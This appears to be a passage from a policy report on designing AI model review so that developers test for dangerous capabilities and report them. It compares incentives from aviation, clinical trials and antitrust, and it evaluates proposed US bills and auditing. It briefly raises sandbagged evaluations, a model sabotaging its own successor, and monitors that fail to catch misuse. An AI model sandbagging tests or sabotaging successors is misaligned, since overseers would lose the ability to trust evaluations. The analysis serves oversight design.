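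The reports are a biased sample too. Pilots often file to get the waiver, so mistakes that somebody may have noticed are probably overrepresented. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous or that its controllers have become stricter. Analysts can use these reports to learn how a mistake happens, but not to estimate how often it happens.

Confidentiality lets the regulator learn about a hazard but prevents it from using the report to pursue the person responsible. That tradeoff is worthwhile when most errors are honest and many people could repeat them, but not when the wrongdoing is deliberate, which is why the exclusions matter. In 1979 the FAA narrowed the original protection, and critics in the industry predicted that it would stop learning about hazards. Pilots kept reporting, so complete immunity doesn't seem to have been necessary.

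### Heart trials before and after registration

A regulator can also make honest reporting easier to check by fixing in advance what researchers must report. Clinical trials measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in the hospital. If researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the data, they can usually find one that improved. Registration requires them to name the main outcome publicly beforehand.

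*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers in the later trials had declared their main outcomes in advance.

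| Publication date | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 | 8% |

If the earlier success rate had continued, about 14 of the 25 later trials would have reported a benefit, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to luck. Failed trials are also less likely to have been hidden than in company research, because these were large, expensive public projects that many people knew about.

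But registration began for all these trials at about the same time, and other things changed too. By 2000 doctors had better standard treatments for heart disease, so a new drug had less room to improve a patient's prospects. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry co-funding was unrelated to the results.

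Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Without registration, researchers might have presented some of these benefits as the main result, making the later trials look much more like the earlier ones. Registration is therefore a plausible cause of much of the drop, though nobody can know which outcomes the researchers would have chosen.

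Most of the late-stage company results that Adda and colleagues studied in the same registry were significant, so registration doesn't make most trials fail. A company chooses which drugs to take forward, while a public agency may pay to test a common treatment that nobody has properly checked. The 8% figure is specific to one kind of trial, and a regulator in another field shouldn't expect a drop of the same size.

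### Conditions the successful schemes share

In each of the four reporting schemes, somebody other than the wrongdoer might reveal the truth.

| Scheme | Who might expose a silent party | What a report earns | Main limit on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA self-audits | Inspectors | Most of the fine waived | No discount for repeat violations or serious harm |
| Cartel leniency | Other cartel members | No prosecution | Full protection only for the first to confess |
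| Export self-disclosure | Competitors, banks and investigators | A lower penalty | The bureau decides how much lower |
| NASA reports | Controllers and other crew | No fine or suspension | Nothing for deliberate acts, crimes or accidents |

Regulators can get others to help detect violations. The Justice Department gave cartel members a reason to report each other, and the export bureau gave competitors a reason to send tips. Both measures make silence riskier without hiring more investigators, but they depend on outsiders or partners knowing something about the violation. They would do little about a violation that only a few loyal employees could recognize.

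The reward also has to be dependable. A cartel member that is first to confess before an investigation knows it will escape prosecution, and a pilot can read the conditions for having a penalty waived before filing a report. An exporter with a serious violation, however, has to trust the bureau's judgment about how much to reduce the penalty. The cartel and aviation schemes have drawn many reports on these terms, although neither protects those who report from every consequence.

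Regulators have kept these rewards from encouraging violations by denying them for the worst conduct or by taking away the profits from it. They also need to judge reports by their seriousness, since both the EPA and the export bureau received many about trivial matters. Handling trivial reports through a quick, separate process frees staff for serious cases, and giving those reports little or no credit would reduce the temptation to use them as cover for serious violations.

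A reward for reporting gives companies only a limited reason to look for problems. The EPA addresses this directly by reducing penalties more for violations found through regular audits, and the export bureau addresses it less directly by considering a company's compliance program. Trial registration goes further, because a researcher who has publicly promised to measure deaths can't easily leave them out of the results, though the researcher still decides which trials to run.

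## Review designs for AI, tested against the evidence

Developers skip tests, hide results or keep models internal because they gain something by it. A rule can remove that gain, but it may also push developers toward another response, just as fines for hiding results discourage testing. It therefore helps to ask how developers would respond to each proposal if the government adopted it.

### Required tests

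To remove the gain from deliberate ignorance, the government can require particular tests and penalize developers that skip them, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. The penalty is hard to set. In the earlier example, a test cost $2 million and reporting a dangerous capability cost $40 million. Suppose that fines for knowing concealment are high enough to make a developer report whatever it finds, and that skipping the test always brings a $15 million fine. A developer that sees a 20% chance of a dangerous capability will test, because testing and reporting will cost it $10 million on average. One that sees an 80% chance would expect to pay $34 million, so it will skip the test and pay the fine.

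A fixed fine therefore fails with the developers whose models most need testing. A regulator that can keep untested models off the market avoids this problem, at least for models the developer wants to sell.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), starting with risk assessments and testing with audits. The usual weakness of such requirements is that companies can satisfy them with a narrow or outdated test. A law could name the dangers, such as hacking and pathogens, and let examiners choose the tests and replace them when they no longer suit newer models.

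### Tests run by outside examiners

Requiring a test doesn't stop a developer from sandbagging it. UK AISI's exercise suggests that tests work better when the examiner runs them with deep access to the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private auditors with such access. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security across the whole company, including models that only employees use. Depending on the audit, they could examine a model's internal workings and training, see how the company divides its computing power, read records of decisions and interview staff. Some of this would help against developer sandbagging, because a company that trained its model to fail a hacking test would have used computing power to do it, and somebody would have had to ask for the training.

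The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more private information and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, fairly soon, for the most advanced developers. Only at the fourth level could an auditor rule out serious deception, and nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth. So for now, auditing could make sandbagging riskier for a developer but couldn't rule it out.

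Auditors also need some independence from the companies that pay them. The reporters who invented a fake hip implant showed the risk of letting manufacturers choose their own certifiers. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardize contracts so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want an official body to oversee auditors and urgent research into other ways of paying them.

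The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. With so few potential clients, a private auditor that offended one might lose a fifth of its possible business. But officials have conflicts of interest too, and after the Fable dispute some developers may fear political treatment more than a strict private auditor. It seems best for the government to run the tests for the gravest dangers and assign private auditors to check the rest.

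Amodei's third principle is to put evaluators inside the company with much the same access as employees, and he writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. They would see a model as it developed, so a company would find it harder to prepare a weakened copy for them. They would also learn nearly everything a rival wants to know, and might come to see the staff as colleagues. Rotating evaluators would make that less likely but would expose the company's secrets to more people.

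### Getting findings out of the company

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* recommends a documentation duty. Such a duty works against underreporting by making a missing record an offense in itself. An inspector would only have to show that a company had run a test and kept no record, not that it had found a dangerous capability and hidden it.

Protecting whistleblowers makes hiding a result riskier, because any employee who has seen the result may reveal it. It doesn't make skipping the test riskier, because there is then no result to reveal. Suppose the protection raises the chance of exposure in the earlier example from 25% to 45%, but only for results that the company already has. With a fine of $100 million, hiding a finding now costs $45 million on average and reporting it costs $40 million, so the developer reports. But not testing still costs only $5 million, compared with $10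 million for testing and reporting, so protection alone leaves the developer better off not testing.

Developers also need somewhere to send a report. Security researchers already have a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Proposals made since 2024 would take a similar approach to dual-use capabilities, meaning AI abilities that can help both attackers and defenders.

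A government coordinator would receive reports from developers and outside researchers, some under a legal duty and some voluntarily. It would sort them by seriousness and pass the important ones to the agencies and companies that could act on them. For example, if a developer found before launch that its model could take over the pumps at a water plant, the coordinator would alert the pumps' maker and the agency responsible for water supplies before everyone else heard about it. The maker and the agency might use the same model to find and repair the flaws.

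If an agency can only approve or refuse a launch, a developer that reports honestly gets a delay in return. Under this arrangement, a coordinator could start protecting the water plants while somebody else decides about the launch. This also partly answers the complaint that review delays defenders, since those most at risk would get help before the model was on sale.

The law would have to define a reportable capability precisely. If the definition were vague, cautious companies would overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports to avoid liability, much as exporters report mislabeled forms. Others would not report because they couldn't tell whether the legal protections covered them. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill from June that would require such reports.

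The most serious objection is that the coordinator's files could leak. They would list systems that AI can break into and nobody has repaired. Developers could send a short notice giving the type of target and the severity, and keep the working attack until a defender needed it. An attacker would still learn something from the notices, so the coordinator would need very good security. A government that couldn't provide it would be wiser to collect less.

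### Models that stay inside the company

Review could cover internal models if it began at training or at first internal use. Officials can measure the computing power that goes into training, but they can't learn much about a finished model by testing a half-trained one. First internal use is a better time because the trained model can be tested, but it is harder to define. A rule might count the employees who use a model, but one engineer can run thousands of copies. A rule that counted the computing power used to run the model inside the company would be harder to evade.

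The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act takes a milder approach. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop later models on their own. This would inform officials without giving developers any reason to withhold a model from them, since a high result would have no consequences.

Amodei goes further and proposes requiring companies to wait after training a new model before using it to help develop a more capable one. The wait could be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can supervise. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

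Critics think a two-week wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Even on his optimistic assumption that dangerously capable models are six generations away, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. The actual delay would be shorter, because research continues with the previous model during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a published model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two.

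These estimates depend on how progress is modeled, but the reason for the small delay is convincing. If the old AI model is nearly as good as the new one, a company loses little by using it for another two months.

A wait could be more useful for review than for slowing AI down. A 30-day examination would fit inside a 60-day wait, so a developer that reported a dangerous capability early in the wait would lose no research time. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would be too short for this examination. Anthropic also decides whether a model "advances the frontier of capabilities", which determines whether the wait applies, and when training has ended, which determines when the wait begins.

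### Requiring release before research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes the waiting period but wants to add a condition. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes barring companies from using a model to help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to prepare a release, and the public version could have safeguards that the internal one lacked. Anthropic, for example, could have used Mythos for AI research as long as Fable was also on sale.

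Patel expects the leading developers to stop releasing anything close to their best models unless something forces them to. A release requires much work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions, which slows research. The reward for reaching superintelligence first may also eventually far exceed what a company can earn from its current models. His amendment would let developers use a model for research only if they also release it. It would therefore bring the most important internal models under any review that release triggers, which is a large advantage over a plain waiting period.

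This proposal could push unsafe models onto the market. Patel replies that a model too dangerous to release is even more dangerous when used internally to build its successor. He argues that a company must solve every problem of public release anyway before it can trust a model with this work.

A monitor that can't catch a model helping to make a bioweapon is a poor guard against a model sabotaging its own successor. But a public model also has to withstand thousands of strangers, some of them criminals, who keep trying to get past its safeguards. Inside the company, a few hundred vetted employees mostly want the safeguards to work, so a model could plausibly be safe enough for them but not for the public. The amendment would let a company shelve such a model, but that would put the company at a serious disadvantage if a rival had released something similar and was using it for research.

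The amendment could also discourage honest reports. If a report delays a launch by a month, the developer currently loses a month of sales. Under Patel's rule, it would also lose a month of research with its best model. The government could avoid this by counting time under review toward the 90 days, or by accepting release to a limited group while the developer fixes a reported problem. It would also need to limit how much weaker the public version may be than the internal model, or companies would satisfy the rule with a version that could do very little.

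### Accepting other countries' tests

If countries accepted each other's test results, a developer would gain less by launching first where testing is quickest, since it wouldn't have to repeat the tests elsewhere. But governments that accepted each other's approvals would have the same trouble Europe had with lenient device certifiers. They could instead accept the measurements and make their own approval decisions. Britain, for instance, could accept CAISI's score on a hacking test, repeat a few questions as a check, and judge for itself whether the score was too high for release.

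This requires governments to show each other their results, which may be hard even for close allies, given September's dispute over UK AISI's early access.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that making AI safe could take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. A long wait imposed only on American companies could therefore let developers outside the rule take the lead. This is a strong objection to long waiting periods, but it applies much less to testing, which takes weeks and can run alongside other work.

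### Triggers that are hard to design around

A rule with several triggers would be harder to design around than the early limits on AI chips. For example, a review could cover any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power in training, passes a hacking test, or does a large share of a company's own research. To avoid that review, a developer would need a model that was small, poor at hacking and little used in its research, and it would not have much reason to build one.

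Spending is a useful trigger because a company can hardly cut it and stay at the frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill now under discussion, places the heaviest duties on the developers that spend the most on AI. It adds up spending over 36 months and includes affiliated companies, so a developer couldn't avoid these duties by moving a large purchase into the next year or by splitting itself in two.

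Tiers like these also help address the worry that large firms will capture the rules. A $5 million audit is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $50 million. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation." They may well be sincere, but their support is still a reason to check whether a proposal would burden their smaller rivals more than them.

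Officials would have to revise the limits often, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a capable model needs. Frequent changes make planning harder for developers, who may start training under one limit and finish under another. Announcing revision dates in advance would help, even if officials kept some of the numbers secret.

### Three bills and a deadline

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. That is a change from July, when, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident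 reports and risk disclosure.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations (July version) | Release of an advanced model | Internal or external deployment |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Government's powers | Can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Must approve a model before release | Sets safety standards, can block release and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

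The SAFE AI Act matches the evidence best. It covers internal models, and its evaluators would work inside the company, where sandbagging is hardest. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 within about six months, so a developer could go through several generations of models before the evaluators arrived.

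The MONITOR Act would require a license for each release, which Hashim and colleagues consider close to what the Trump administration already does in practice. Licensing gives officials firm control over what the public can use, but it also gives developers more reason to keep a model internal. It could also make banks and power companies wait for a model that would help them repair their systems, unless the law let selected defenders use it during the review.

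The FRONTIER Act's July version covers a company from the moment it starts training a large enough model, so a developer couldn't avoid coverage by not releasing its models. But if the revised bill keeps the same computing threshold, a company could build very capable models without crossing it.

The published summaries say little about developers that report their own dangerous findings. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises compulsory incident reports and civil penalties under the SAFE AI Act, but mentions no reduction in penalties for a company that comes forward. Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't mention one in any of the three bills. Incident reports also cover events that have already happened, such as break-ins, whereas officials would want to hear about a dangerous capability before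 anyone used it. If the final texts don't reduce penalties for developers that report such findings, developers will report mainly when they expect to be caught. Adding a reduction would be fairly simple, since the export and environmental agencies already have similar policies.

The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. An auditor's value will depend on whether it sees internal models and unedited test records, and on whether anyone in government reads its findings. A developer that can pick its auditor, set the terms and receive the only full copy of the report would meet the deadline while disclosing little.

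### A serious finding one week before launch

Suppose a developer has told the government that its new model is poor at attacking the controllers that run power stations. A week before launch, an engineer gives the model better tools and it takes over a controller within an hour. The company loses $10 million in sales for each week of delay. A safeguard against this kind of attack would take two weeks to build. If the company hides the finding and someone exposes it, the fine is $200 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

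If only release requires a license, reporting the finding reopens the review, which takes six weeks, and the company also pays $10 million for its inaccurate application. If it launches and says nothing, there is a 25% chance of exposure. It could also blame a technical problem, postpone the launch for two weeks and add the safeguard without telling anyone, which lowers the chance of exposure to 10%.

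Under continuous access with credit for reporting, government examiners already work inside the company and know the model, so they need only the two weeks that the safeguard takes. They waive the fine for the inaccurate application, and they would probably notice a hidden finding. The table shows the expected cost of each move in millions of dollars.

| Developer's move | Release-triggered license | Continuous access with credit |
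|---|---|---|
| Launch on time and say nothing | 25% × 200 = 50 | 70% × 200 = 140 |
| Add the safeguard and say nothing | 20 + 10% × 200 = 40 | 20 + 60% × 200 = 140 |
| Report the finding | 60 + 10 = 70 | 20 |

Under the license, the developer does best by fixing its own model quietly, while under continuous access it does best by reporting the attack. A quiet fix makes the developer's customers safer, but nobody warns the power stations, and a rival's model may learn the same attack next month.

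In this example, reporting is $50 million cheaper for the developer under continuous access. The faster decision accounts for $40 million of that, and credit for reporting accounts for the other $10 million. Some people will object that the credit excuses a company that came within a week of launching a dangerous model. The government could keep the $10 million fine, and the developer would still report.

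If a more serious finding required a safeguard that took ten weeks to build, reporting it would cost the developer $100 million in lost sales, even with a quick, friendly examiner. A developer with a 25% chance of being exposed would do better to launch and keep quiet, at an expected cost of $50 million. One with a 70% chance would still report. Credit and speed can therefore be enough to get developers to report moderate dangers, but for the gravest ones, examiners must also be likely to find out anyway. Shortening the hold to encourage reporting would defeat its purpose by allowing release before the safeguard is ready.

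The developer can also avoid review under the license by cancelling the launch. If it expects to finish a better model in three weeks, it can lose $30 million in sales and keep using this one internally, where no review applies. Examiners inside the company would know about the finding whether or not the launch went ahead.

The engineer's manager might also step in earlier and stop the test, after the model has done something odd with a controller but before anyone has confirmed an attack. The company would then have no finding to report, but examiners with continuous access could finish the test themselves.
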